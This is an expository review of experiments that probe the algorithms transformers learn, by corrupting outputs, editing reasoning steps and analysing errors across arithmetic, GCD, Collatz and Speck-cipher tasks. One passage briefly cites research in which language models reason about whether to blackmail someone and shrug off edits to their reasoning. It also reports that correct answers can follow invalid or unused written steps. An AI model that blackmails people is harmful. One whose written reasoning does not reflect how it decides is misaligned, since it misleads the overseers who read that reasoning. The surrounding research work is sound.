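They made two kinds of change while the decoder was generating its output. In a *token change*, they inserted, removed or flipped a token. In a *position swap*, they kept the token but gave it the position vector of another place in the sequence.

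### Natural order: the network goes by position

Changing tokens had little effect on the natural-order network, which could still write the rest of the answer correctly, but swapping position vectors changed what it wrote next. When the researchers moved the position vector that normally comes just before the flipped digits, the network immediately wrote an X1 followed by X0s. When they gave a token in the middle of the answer the position vector of the last token, the network stopped.

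From this they reconstructed the procedure:

1. Work out from the question how long the answer will be and where the copied part ends.
2. Copy the digits up to that position.
3. Write one X1, then X0s until the end.

For example, 43 is 01 X0 X1 X0 X1 X1, and the right answer is 01 X0 X1 X1 X0 X0. The copied part is the first three tokens. Suppose the network has written only 01, and the tester gives that token the position vector of the third token. If the network follows the procedure, it will write X1 next instead of the correct X0.

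These results rule out a procedure that chooses what to write based on the values of the earlier digits. They also lead to a prediction about ordinary questions, because the procedure needs a 0 to turn into a 1. Seven is 01 X1 X1, which has no 0, and the right answer is eight, 01 X0 X0 X0, which is one token longer than the question.

The natural-order network failed on every test number of this kind. In 91% of all its failures at the usual learning rate, the output was one X0 too short. For seven, that error gives 01 X0 X0, which is four.

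The failures alone are weak evidence for the procedure, because only 17 of the 131,072 training numbers consist entirely of 1s and the reverse-order networks also tended to fail on such numbers. The missing X0 is more specific, but the procedure doesn't clearly predict it. Followed literally, the procedure copies nothing and writes X1 X0 X0 X0. Zhang and colleagues base their explanation of the error on the outputs they observed. They say that the position just before the run of 1s now falls in the padding, where both X1 and 01 are plausible first tokens, and that choosing 01 leads the network to stop too soon. The reconstructed procedure was therefore better at predicting which questions would fail than what the network would write.

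### Reverse order: an earlier 1 starts the copying

In the reverse order, either the question or an X1 already in the answer could determine when copying starts. The table shows what each candidate predicts when the tester changes an early X0 in the answer to an X1. The question is 23 (X1 X1 X1 X0 01), and the right answer is 24 (X0 X0 X0 X1 01).

| Changed partial answer | Continuation if the question decides | Continuation if an earlier X1 decides |
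|---|---|---|
| X1 | X0 X0 X1 01 | X1 X1 X0 01 |
| X0 X1 | X0 X1 01 | X1 X0 01 |

Zhang and colleagues tried this on every X0 in the flipped part except the last. In about 93% of cases, the network copied the rest of the question perfectly, matching the prediction in the last column. This rules out the view that the question alone determines when copying starts. It also rules out the view that the network just repeats the planted X1, which would not reproduce the later digits. In the remaining cases, the network began by writing X1s but went wrong after a few tokens.

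In an uncorrupted answer, the network still needs the question to determine where the first X1 goes. Planting an X1 shows only what happens after that token appears.

### The learning rate may change the procedure

The learning rate controls the size of each training update. At the usual rate, one attention head in the natural-order network focused on the last digit before the flipping started. At low rates, no head did this, and position swaps redirected the network less reliably on longer numbers.

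Low-rate networks also generalised worse. When the training numbers ended only in short runs of 1s, these networks' test accuracy fell more steeply, even though their training accuracy was nearly perfect. This restriction made little difference to reverse-order networks at either rate.

The position swaps show that networks trained at low rates follow the reconstructed procedure less often, but they don't show what those networks do instead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks trained at different rates may learn different algorithms, but the low-rate networks could also be running the same procedure less reliably.

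### Counting through random numbers

A planted X1 changes one token, whereas Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, replaced the whole partial answer with random numbers. Their six-layer transformers learned to count from one number to another. Given "2 5 >", the network should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop token. Each number is a single token, so the network doesn't have to handle digits.

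The intended algorithm writes the start number first. After that it looks at the last number written, stops if this equals the end number, and otherwise adds one. A network could instead keep track of how many numbers it has written, add that to the start number, and stop at the right length. The two algorithms always agree when the network counts correctly, but not on sequences like these:

| Prompt and partial answer | Last-number algorithm | Length algorithm |
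|---|---|---|
| 2 9 > 2 7 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 5 > 2 5 | Stop | 4 |
| 2 5 > 2 8 7 3 | 4 | Stop |

Zhou and colleagues ran four tests on random sequences:

- **Starting.** The first number written should be the start number.
- **Adding one.** After any number other than the end number, the next should be one higher.
- **Stopping.** The network should stop after the end number.
- **Not stopping early.** It should not stop anywhere else.

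All the networks were nearly perfect at starting and adding one, even on sequences longer than those in training. The starting test provides little evidence about damaged output, because the network makes that prediction before it reads any of the random numbers. The adding-one result is much more informative, because it rules out both the length algorithm and memorised stretches of counting as the way these networks choose the next number.

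Networks trained only on short sequences often failed to stop after the end number in long ones, while networks trained on longer sequences stopped more reliably. The short-sequence networks that generalised poorly also stopped too early, even at lengths they had trained on. Such a network may rely partly on length, or it may stop once a number reaches or passes the end number, which never happens early in correct counting. The four tests don't distinguish these possibilities.

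Zhou and colleagues conclude that the networks' behaviour closely matches the intended algorithm. The evidence that the networks add one is strong, but they tested only one network for each maximum training length, and chose one that generalised well. Other networks trained the same way may behave differently.

### Wrong digits in a sum

When a network adds numbers, the order in which it writes the answer's digits affects how much information it needs at each step. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) trained networks with about 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. Some wrote the answer in the usual order, as in 128 + 367 = 495, and others in reverse, as 594.

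In the reverse order, each step needs only two digits and a carry. If $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and $c_i$ is the incoming carry, then

$$C_i = (A_i + B_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{A_i + B_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

In the plain order, even the first digit can depend on every column, because a carry can pass from the lowest column to the highest. For example, changing 999 + 0 to 999 + 1 changes the first digit of the sum.

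The researchers altered the first two digits of the model's answer and checked the third. A *random* change replaced the pair with a wrong one. A *precise* change moved only the second digit up or down by one. They counted how often the third digit was exactly right and how often it was within one of the right digit, treating 9 and 0 as neighbours.

| Change to earlier digits | Order | Third digit exact | Third digit within one |
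|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain | 49.88% | 61.55% |
| Random | Reverse | 81.26% | 100% |
| Precise | Plain | 99.85% | 100% |
| Precise | Reverse | 90.47% | 100% |

Every error in the reverse order was off by one, the size of a carry, so the network evidently added the right two digits and sometimes got the carry wrong. Changing earlier digits would have had no effect if the network had computed the carry from the question alone, and the network would have been right only about half the time if it had chosen the carry at random.

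The network may partly infer the carry from the digit it has just written. In 128 + 367, the middle column adds 2, 6 and a carried 1 to give 9. If the tester changes the 9 to a 1, the written digit is smaller than both of the digits above it, which normally means there was a carry. A network using this clue would write 5 instead of 4 as the hundreds digit.

The plain-order result is more surprising. In this order the third digit is the lowest, so it depends only on 8 + 7 and needs no carry. A network that calculated it directly from the question would score 100% regardless of the earlier output. The network scored only 49.88% when that output was randomly changed, which rules this out. Lee and colleagues conclude that the digit depends on earlier output in a complicated way.

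The experiment does not identify that dependence. Random changes could alter two digits by large amounts, while precise changes altered a single digit by 1, so either the number of changed digits or the size of the change could explain the difference. The plain-order networks were also less accurate on undamaged sums, at about 87% compared with nearly 100% for the reverse-order networks.

### Training on false steps

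Lee and colleagues also trained networks to write a *scratchpad*, a list of intermediate steps, before the answer. Each line gave the digit and the carry for one column. In some training sets they replaced the digits, the carries or both with random values, but kept the final answers correct.

Networks trained on false steps needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. So a network that writes steps and then gives the right answer may not have used the steps. A network trained on correct steps may still use them, because it may have learned a different procedure.

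Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues found something similar with a harder task in *Beyond Semantics* (2025). They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find a path through a maze. Before giving the path, each network wrote out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. A program checked whether the steps were a valid A* search of that maze.

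One training set paired each maze with the search steps from a different maze. The network trained on it solved 83.3% of the test mazes, compared with 79.9% for a network trained on the right steps and 10.0% for one trained without any steps. None of the first network's correct paths followed a valid search. Writing extra tokens helped even when they didn't describe the maze.

Even after training on the right steps, about 19% of the network's correct paths on a second type of maze came after invalid steps. A correct path is therefore not enough to establish that a network runs A*, even when convincing search steps precede it.

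### Editing the steps of a multiplication

A tester can check whether a network uses its written steps by changing one and calculating what should follow if it does. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model they had fine-tuned on long multiplication. The model wrote a digit and a carry for each small multiplication, then the partial results, then their sum.

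The researchers changed one number, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and had written a carry of 2 after 3 × 7 = 21. They changed the carry to 4. The model then wrote 59471 instead of the correct 59451, as expected if it used the new carry in the next step (9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65).

Across 9,999 edits to products of two four-digit numbers, the final output matched the prediction 7,383 times, or about 74%. The failures fell into these groups:

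| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut that bypassed the changed value | 1,291 |
| It added the partial results incorrectly | 767 |
| A partial result did not match its digits | 496 |
| It copied a partial result incorrectly | 6 |
| Other errors | 56 |

The shortcuts mostly involved multiplying by 0 or 1. In one case, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000. The next digit changed as predicted, but the model still gave the partial result as 7967000. It had apparently copied 7967 from the question instead of assembling the digits it had just written. Both methods give the same result when the working is unedited, so the edit was needed to tell them apart.

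The 74% figure is evidence that the model doesn't generally ignore the numbers it writes, but it may overstate how often the model calculates with them. Some edits changed the final result in the last line of working, where the model could match the prediction just by repeating the edited number.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school mathematics problems and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by 4 points without that line. When the line was present, corruption mainly affected the place the model read the answer from, not where it did the calculation.

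Garcia recommends three checks: whether the model can answer from the question alone, whether the working states the answer, and whether corruption has the same effect at every position. Zhu and colleagues' experiment does well on the first check, because models trained to answer without writing out any working had difficulty with three-digit multiplication. Reporting the success rate separately for each kind of edited number would help with the other two.

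### Hiding a step instead of changing it

Another approach keeps the text intact but stops later tokens from attending to part of it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) blocked attention to individual statements while Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, worked through addition problems. Dalton compared three versions of the model: one trained on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and a final one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

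Each statement's importance score measured how much the model's predictions for a later step or the answer changed when that statement was hidden. Statements that applied a carry scored higher in the two later versions than in the first. In the final version, carry-related statements also scored higher than randomly chosen statements, which are a useful control because hiding any text might disturb the model a little. Formatting and repetitions of the question scored low in all three versions.

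Greater sensitivity to carries did not always mean better answers. The version trained on preferences was about as sensitive as the final version but gained less accuracy. When Dalton gave each version working written by the others, all three did best with the final version's working. The written steps therefore seem to have improved more than the versions' ability to use them.

Hiding a carry can show that later predictions depend on it, but it is a less specific test than changing the carry from 2 to 4. A high score means only that the predictions changed, and the new predictions may not match what the addition algorithm would give.

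### Could the damage create the behaviour?

Training never includes corrupted partial outputs, so corrupting one might trigger behaviour that the network doesn't use to produce its ordinary answers. If so, the tester would learn how the network handles corruption rather than how it solves the task.

This objection is more serious for some changes than for others. In the reverse-order binary task, every planted X1 produces the beginning of a normal answer to another question. For example, the answer to any even number starts with X1, and the network then copies the rest. Only the combination of question and beginning is new, so the planted token probably triggers the network's ordinary copying. Position swaps are more artificial because they put the position vectors in an order that no question produces.

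Confusion could easily explain why accuracy on the last digit of a plain-order sum fell to about 50%, but it is a poor explanation for a network copying the rest of a binary number perfectly in 93% of cases, or changing 59451 to 59471. A candidate algorithm predicted those exact outputs.

Even an exact prediction leaves some doubt, because a network might use both the question and its earlier output to decide when to copy, and follow the earlier output only when they conflict. The planted X1 shows which one the network follows when they conflict, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the other in undamaged answers.

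Testers can also make the opposite mistake, because a model that continues correctly after an edit may normally rely on the changed text but have detected a conflict and recovered. *Thought Branches* (2025) found signs of this in language models reasoning about decisions such as whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten edits to the reasoning had almost no effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them. Replacing a sentence with an alternative that the model itself had generated had much larger effects. This is less of a concern for small networks trained only on correct binary sums, because their training included no examples of recovering from mistakes.

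Asking a model whether someone has edited its reasoning isn't a reliable way to find out whether the edit affects how it responds. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models detected edits with only very modest accuracy, but a model could still respond differently to an edit that it fails to report. Direct questions are also biased because models tend to answer yes, as the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) points out.

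A tester can sometimes leave the model's output intact. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to write a running result after each item in a sequence. For one task, addition modulo 60, they divided the numbers into groups and drew each training sequence from a single group, then tested the networks on sequences that mixed the groups.

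The mixed sequences were new, but the running totals took the same values as before. A network that worked only from the question would face unfamiliar combinations, while one that added the next number to the last total would not. The transformers solved the mixed sequences perfectly, which suggests that they used the totals they had written. The researchers note that this rules out some shortcuts based on the question alone, but perhaps not all.

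## Arithmetic on rare carries, longer numbers and other hard inputs

Testers can also give a network harder questions without tampering with its output. The hardest addition problems are often those with a *carry cascade*, in which a carry passes through columns whose digits add up to 9. In 555 + 446, the units add up to 11, so we write 1 and carry 1. The tens add up to 9, and the carry makes 10, so we write 0 and carry 1 again. The same happens in the hundreds, and the answer is 1001.

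Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied one-layer transformers that add numbers and write the highest digit first. According to a later paper, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, the one-layer network gave 0901 for this sum. A simple shortcut produces exactly that answer:

1. Add the two digits in each column.
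2. Add 1 if the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more by themselves.
3. Write the last digit of the result.

The tens digits and the hundreds digits each add up to 9, so the shortcut carries nothing out of either column. The hundreds digit of the answer stays at 9 and the thousands digit stays at 0.

### One column or two?

Other results for the one-layer networks don't fit this shortcut. Quirke and Barez published pseudocode for a rule that checks one column further, and also adds 1 if the next column adds up to 9 and the column after that reaches 10. The table shows what each rule predicts.

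| Sum | Full carry | One-column rule | Two-column rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 045 + 046 | 0091 | 0091 | 0091 |
| 045 + 055 | 0100 | 0000 | 0100 |
| 445 + 555 | 1000 | 0900 | 0000 |
| 555 + 446 | 1001 | 0901 | 0001 |

The network did well on sums like 45 + 55 and badly on sums like 445 + 555. Only the two-column rule predicts both results.

The error rate also supports the two-column rule. Two random digits add up to 9 with probability 0.1 and to at least 10 with probability 0.45. The two-column rule fails when a column that reaches 10 has two columns adding up to 9 directly to its left. A five-digit sum has three places where this can happen, so the rule fails on 3 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.35% of random sums. The one-column rule fails on about 17%. When Quirke and colleagues tested a one-layer network on a million sums, it made 12,621 errors, or 1.26%, which is close to the two-column rule's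 rate if the sums were uniformly random. This error rate is stronger evidence than the single answer 0901, which may come from a different training run.

Quirke and Barez based their rule partly on *ablation*, disabling part of a network to see what changes. The network had three attention heads. Disabling the one that seemed to add each column's digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. They suggest, but did not test, that the rest of the layer then works like a table with 60 entries, one for each combination of the heads' results.

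### The same shortcut in language models

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that a similar rule describes how language models such as Mistral and Gemma add. To write the first digit of a sum, the models behave as if they estimate the carry from the next column alone. For sums of two numbers, this rule gets the first digit right 97% of the time.

The rule also predicts lower accuracy when more numbers are added. With four numbers, a carry can be as large as 3, so the next column's total leaves its carry uncertain more often. If that column adds up to 18, for example, it passes on 1 or 2 depending on the carry from the column after it. Of the 37 possible column totals, 9 are uncertain, and the rule's accuracy falls to 88%. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts. This is better evidence than the two-number results because the rule was not fitted to the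 new errors.

### A carry with three possible values

Quirke and colleagues could not fix the one-layer network by adding more cascades to its training data or by giving it more attention heads, but adding a second layer worked. They then trained 46 transformers, mostly with two or three layers, to add numbers of 5 to 15 digits, subtract them, or do both. Cascades and other hard cases influenced 60% of the training data. Twenty-nine of the networks made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

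From the internals of the accurate networks, the researchers derived an algorithm that works from left to right. It gives each column one of three values:

- **1** if the digits add up to 10 or more, so the column certainly passes on a carry.
- **0** if they add up to 8 or less, so it certainly doesn't.
- **U**, for uncertain, if they add up to 9.

Nothing can carry into the units column, so a total of 9 there counts as 0. The algorithm then combines each column's value with the value of the columns to its right. A 1 or a 0 stays as it is, because the carry is already settled. A U takes the value of the columns to its right, which may still be U.

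For 555 + 446, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the hundreds column passes on a carry:

| Columns read | Their values | Carry from the hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | U | U |
| Hundreds and tens | U, U | U |
| All three | U, U, 1 | 1 |

The first digit is therefore 1. The tens and units columns also pass on a carry, so the hundreds and tens digits both become 0, and the answer is 1001. If the second number were 444, the units column would have the value 0, no column would pass on a carry, and the answer would be 0999.

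Subtraction works the same way, with borrows in place of carries. A column certainly borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, certainly doesn't if it is larger, and may or may not borrow if the two are equal.

### Trying to refute the account

The accurate networks make too few errors to form a useful pattern, and any correct addition algorithm would give the same answers as the three-valued one. The evidence for the three-valued algorithm therefore comes from inside the networks, where Quirke and colleagues looked for results that would contradict their account. They discarded several earlier accounts that failed such tests.

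A program searched each network for parts that could perform each step of the algorithm. A part had to draw on the right digits and come after the steps it depended on, and the program checked its role by ablation. All 27 accurate networks that could add contained every required part in a valid order, although different attention heads did the same job in different networks. Some networks also calculated a simpler two-valued carry that the algorithm doesn't need.

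The researchers studied four networks more closely using activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one sum into a run on another. When the copied value differed only in the carry that decided an answer digit, only that digit changed. Control patches that left the carry the same did not have this effect.

They also tested whether the parts they had found were enough on their own. In a five-digit adder, they kept 48 of 152 parts and replaced the output of the rest with average values. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts. In a harsher version of the test, they replaced the other outputs with values from different sums, and the network kept 62% of its accuracy.

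The account did worse on subtraction. In a six-digit network that could both add and subtract, the identified parts kept 89% of the accuracy on addition, but only about 50% on subtraction with a positive answer and 37% with a negative one. The search had missed about ten attention heads that deliver the borrow, because several heads did the same job and disabling any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring the missed heads raised the accuracy kept on subtraction to at least 94%, while restoring the same number of random parts made little difference.

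The researchers could not identify a head that selects the column that decides a carry, and in networks for longer numbers they could not clearly trace where the carry comes from. They tested whether the identified parts were enough using only one training run for each kind of network.

### Do failures on longer numbers show a wrong algorithm?

A network that fails on longer numbers may have learned the wrong algorithm, or it may apply the right one with components that work only at familiar lengths. *Attend or Perish* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to add two numbers and write the lowest digit first. The model got 96.87% of sums right when the numbers had one to four digits, but only 1.61% when they had five to ten.

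For each digit of the answer, the researchers marked the earlier tokens that any correct method would need. The share of attention on those tokens fell from about 14% on short sums to 8% on long ones. This suggests the model had trouble finding the right digits, but the evidence is indirect. A longer sum has more tokens for attention to spread across, and the researchers point out that a model can run a correct algorithm while giving some attention to irrelevant tokens. In another task, the model's attention to the needed tokens was higher when it made errors.

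Accuracy on whole answers can't settle the question either, because one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. The individual digits would be more informative. If the model loses only its carries, its wrong digits should be one too low. If it adds digits from the wrong columns, its errors should vary in size. If it has learned to stop after a certain number of digits, it should write the low digits correctly and then end the answer too soon.

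Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that a recognisable carry procedure can fail to extend to longer numbers. Two-layer transformers learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly. Ablating the last part of the second layer left the digits mostly correct in columns without an incoming carry, but in columns with one, the digit was exactly one too low in 86% to 100% of cases. The networks therefore added the carry in a separate step, but they could add six-digit numbers only after training on a few longer sums.

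This is good evidence that a network can fail on longer numbers and still use a carry procedure on shorter ones. Such a failure does show that the network didn't learn to add numbers of every length. The one-column and two-column shortcuts, by contrast, are wrong even for three-digit numbers, so length doesn't explain their errors.

### Dropped carries and unreliable memory

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) gives some early examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models added 8493 and 2357 correctly. On a sum of two eight-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right, but GPT-3.5 wrote a 0 instead of a 5, an error that a missing carry can't explain.

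GPT-4's error on a 16-digit sum has a clearer pattern:

| | |
|---|---|
| Question | 9991999919909993 + 6109199190990097 |
| Correct answer | 16101199110900090 |
| GPT-4's answer | 16101199100890090 |

Three digits are wrong, and each is one too low (counting 9 as one below 0). Every column in this sum passes on a carry. In five of the 16 columns, the digits add up to 9, so the column passes on a carry only because it receives one. All three missing carries come from these five columns. If GPT-4 had dropped three carries at random, all three would come from these columns about 2% of the time.

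Neither shortcut reproduces the answer. The one-column rule would drop all five carries, and the two-column rule would drop only two. An adder that sometimes loses a carry in a cascade fits better. But this is a single answer, and Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked their examples.

To study such failures systematically, they trained transformers on a simpler task. Each string contains instructions to store a bit (0 or 1), ignore a bit, or read back the last bit stored. In training, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The test strings had the same length, but the share of "ignore" instructions was 98% in some and only 10% in others.

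The transformers made occasional errors on both kinds of string, and the error rate varied between training runs and within a single run. LSTMs made no errors in any of 100 runs. The researchers considered a candidate algorithm that uses only the most recent tokens. It would fail when the stored value is far back in the string, but more often than the transformers did, and it would not explain their failures when the value is nearby. A correct procedure with an unreliable memory fits the results better, although the researchers describe their analysis of the mechanism as preliminary.

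Changing a network's architecture can let it handle much longer inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a modified attention layer that stays correct at a thousand times its training size, on a task where ordinary attention fails.

### Wrong matrices with the right eigenvalues

A wrong answer can also be partly right. A symmetric matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, called *eigenvectors*, by factors called *eigenvalues*. Charton (2022), in *What is my math transformer doing?*, trained a transformer to find both for 5×5 matrices. An answer counted as correct if its eigenvalues and eigenvectors combined to reproduce the original matrix to within 5%.

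The network was right 92.0% of the time, but its eigenvalues were within 1% of the true ones in 99.9% of cases. Its predicted eigenvectors nearly always had the correct length of 1, and most errors came from eigenvectors that were not quite perpendicular. On six-by-six matrices, accuracy fell to 43%, but the eigenvalues were still within 1% in 99.6% of cases.

These errors are evidence that the network doesn't merely blend the answers to similar training examples, since blending would probably give wrong eigenvalues too. They also suggest that the network can get the eigenvalues right independently of the directions. But many methods calculate eigenvalues, and the errors don't show which one the network uses.

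Charton also trained networks to find only the eigenvalues, using different kinds of random matrix. The usual kind has eigenvalues that follow a semicircle distribution. Another kind has eigenvalues that follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values. A network trained on semicircle matrices and a network trained on Laplace matrices both scored 100% on semicircle matrices. On Laplace matrices, the semicircle-trained network scored 39% and the Laplace-trained network scored 100%. The Laplace-trained network also scored 100% on five other kinds of matrix that it had not trained on.

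### Greatest common divisors without Euclid's method

In a later study, the errors determined the network's rule almost completely. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained transformers to find the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, each up to a million. The networks read and wrote the numbers in different bases. Three rules described almost all of their answers:

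1. The network gives the same answer to nearly all pairs with the same greatest common divisor.
2. It is right only when that divisor is on a list of products of the base's prime factors. In base 10, the list contains numbers such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 20.
3. For any other divisor, it gives the largest number on the list that divides it.

The same pair can therefore get different answers in different bases:

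| Correct divisor | Answer in base 2 | Answer in base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |

The last digits of a number are enough to test for these divisors. In base 2, for example, a number is divisible by 4 if it ends in two zeros. A network that ran Euclid's method should find that the greatest common divisor of 7 and 14 is 7, since this takes only one division, but these networks answered 1.

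Ordinary accuracy hid the problem. The base-10 network got 84.7% of random pairs right, although it could find only 13 of the divisors from 1 to 100. The probability that two random numbers have greatest common divisor $k$ is about

$$P(k) = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

so about 61% of pairs have a divisor of 1 and large divisors are rare. Adding up these probabilities for the divisors on the base-10 list gives about 84%, close to the network's accuracy. Charton exposed the gaps with a second test set in which every divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common.

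With longer training, some networks added new primes to the list. One network in base 1000 seemed to stop improving for about 100 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its accuracy on pairs with divisor 3 then rose from 0.2% to 93% in five epochs, and its accuracy on multiples of 3 rose afterward. Charton concludes that the networks learn a kind of sieve, unrelated to Euclid's method, that sorts pairs by one divisor after another.

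A network can keep grouping inputs in much the same way while its answer for a group changes. When Charton made all greatest common divisors equally frequent in training, a base-10 network still grouped together pairs whose divisors were 1, 3, 7, 9 and so on, but its answer for the group kept changing. It answered 1 at one point, mostly 19 an epoch later and 73 an epoch after that. Over those epochs, its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% and then to 4%.

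### Right arithmetic with the wrong number of steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used a task with two loops. It starts with an odd number $n$:

1. While the number is odd, replace it with $(3n+1)/2$.
2. While the result is even, halve it.

For example, the first loop runs once, turning 13 into 20, and the second runs twice, giving 10 and then 5. The task comes from the Collatz conjecture, which is about what happens when these steps are repeated.

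They trained 56 transformers on numbers up to a trillion, one for each base from 2 to 57. Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. For each pair of loop lengths, the networks were usually either almost always right or almost always wrong. Four examples show how the pairs that a network had learned determined its accuracy:

| Base | Accuracy | Loop lengths learned (first, second) |
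|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | (1, 1) |
| 11 | 37% | (1, 1), (2, 1) |
| 5 | 55% | Also (1, 2), (3, 1) |
| 27 | 71% | Also (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) |

The loops run $k$ and $k'$ times on a fraction $2^{-(k+k')}$ of inputs. The base-11 network therefore handles $1/4 + 1/8 = 37.5\%$ of inputs, which matches its score.

The errors follow the same pattern. When the second loop is too long, the network uses the largest number of halvings it has learned for that length of the first loop. By this rule, the base-11 network would answer 10 for 13, because it halves only once. When the first loop is too long, most wrong answers are close to what the network would get by running that loop the largest number of times it has learned and halving once.

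An early clue to the algorithm was that 25% of the base-27 network's answers were even, although the correct answer is always odd. These made up 88% of its errors, whereas guessing would make only about half of the errors even. Many of its wrong answers were exactly two, four or eight times the correct one, and these and the correct answers together made up 93% of its output. Across all the bases, more than 90% of errors came from correct arithmetic with the wrong loop lengths.

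Even the base-24 network, one of the most accurate, was always wrong when the first loop ran 11 or more times. Only about one odd number in 1,000 causes this many loops, so these errors hardly affect accuracy on a random test, but such numbers are easy to construct because they end in at least eleven 1s in binary. Charton and Narayanan conclude that none of the networks learned a general algorithm.

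The researchers also describe their findings as a full account of the learned algorithms. The rules predict most of the outputs, including the wrong ones, but they don't explain how a network determines the loop lengths. Those lengths depend on the last binary digits of the input, which are hard to work out from a number written in an odd base. When the researchers trained networks just to convert numbers between bases, almost all of them failed except on easy conversions such as base 4 to base 2. It is still unknown how the odd-base networks get the information they need.

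## Masked ciphertexts and networks that recognise a block cipher

A tester can also learn what a network relies on by destroying one kind of information in its input and keeping the rest. *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019) describes a network that suits this approach. It receives two encrypted messages and predicts whether the originals differed in one particular way. Unlike a language model that decodes text ciphers, it never recovers a message.

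The encryption method is Speck, a *block cipher* that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a block of bits, the *plaintext*, into a scrambled block of the same size, the *ciphertext*. The version Gohr studied has 32-bit blocks and a 64-bit key. It normally scrambles each block in 22 rounds, but Gohr weakened it by using only 5 to 8.

Gohr trained a network for each number of rounds on millions of ciphertext pairs. A pair is *real* if the second plaintext is the first with one particular bit flipped, and *random* if the two plaintexts are unrelated. Each kind makes up about half of the data, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

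### Ciphertext differences

XOR, written ⊕, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1010 ⊕ 0110 = 1100. The XOR of two ciphertexts is called their *difference*.

After only a few rounds, Speck scrambles its blocks imperfectly, so some differences are much more common than others in real pairs. The classical method uses a *difference table*, which lists the probability of each ciphertext difference in real pairs. It accepts a pair as real if the pair's difference is more probable in real pairs than in random ones, where each difference has a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion.

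Gohr's code page, *deep speck*, gives the size of the table as about 35 gigabytes for each number of rounds. The network has only about 100,000 parameters, but it was more accurate:

| Rounds | Difference table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

No method that uses only differences can beat an exact table, so these results suggest that the network uses something else as well. But Gohr's table is an approximation that treats the rounds as independent, and the network might simply have learned more accurate probabilities. There are at least three candidate algorithms:

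- The network uses only the ciphertext difference.
- It uses the difference together with the values of the ciphertexts.
- It exploits the *key schedule*, the procedure that turns the 64-bit key into a separate 16-bit key for each round.

### The masking test

To separate the difference-only candidate from the other two, Gohr changed the ciphertexts without changing their difference. The tester picks a random string $M$, called a mask, and XORs both ciphertexts with it. The mask then cancels out of the difference:

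$$(C \oplus M) \oplus (C' \oplus M) = C \oplus C'$$

For example, the 4-bit ciphertexts 1010 and 0110 have the difference 1100. The mask 0011 turns them into 1001 and 0101, and the difference is still 1100.

Gohr gave the trained networks a mixture of real pairs and masked real pairs, without further training. A network that used only differences would accept the same share of both kinds and score 50%. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, 2021) reports that the networks scored 70.7% at five rounds, 60.6% at six, 55.1% at seven and 50.7% at eight. These scores refute the difference-only candidate, although the evidence at eight rounds is much weaker.

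However, the networks do use the difference. The five-round network accepted about 90% of real pairs and 5% of random pairs. If masked pairs made up half of the test, its score implies that it accepted about 49% of them. So a likely difference greatly raised a pair's chance of being accepted, even after the mask had scrambled the ciphertext values.

Unfamiliarity is not a good explanation for the rejected pairs, because any two 32-bit strings can occur as a random pair in training. Masking changes only how often each pair occurs.

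### A mask that imitates a different key

Gohr also tried a more restricted mask, which uses the same 16-bit word for both halves of the ciphertext. To see why this tests the key-schedule candidate, we need to look at how a round of Speck works. It takes the left half $l$, the right half $r$ and the round key $k$, and calculates

$$l' = ((l \ggg 7) + r) \oplus k, \qquad r' = (r \lll 2) \oplus l'$$

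The arrows mean rotating the bits to the right or left, and the addition drops any carry beyond 16 bits.

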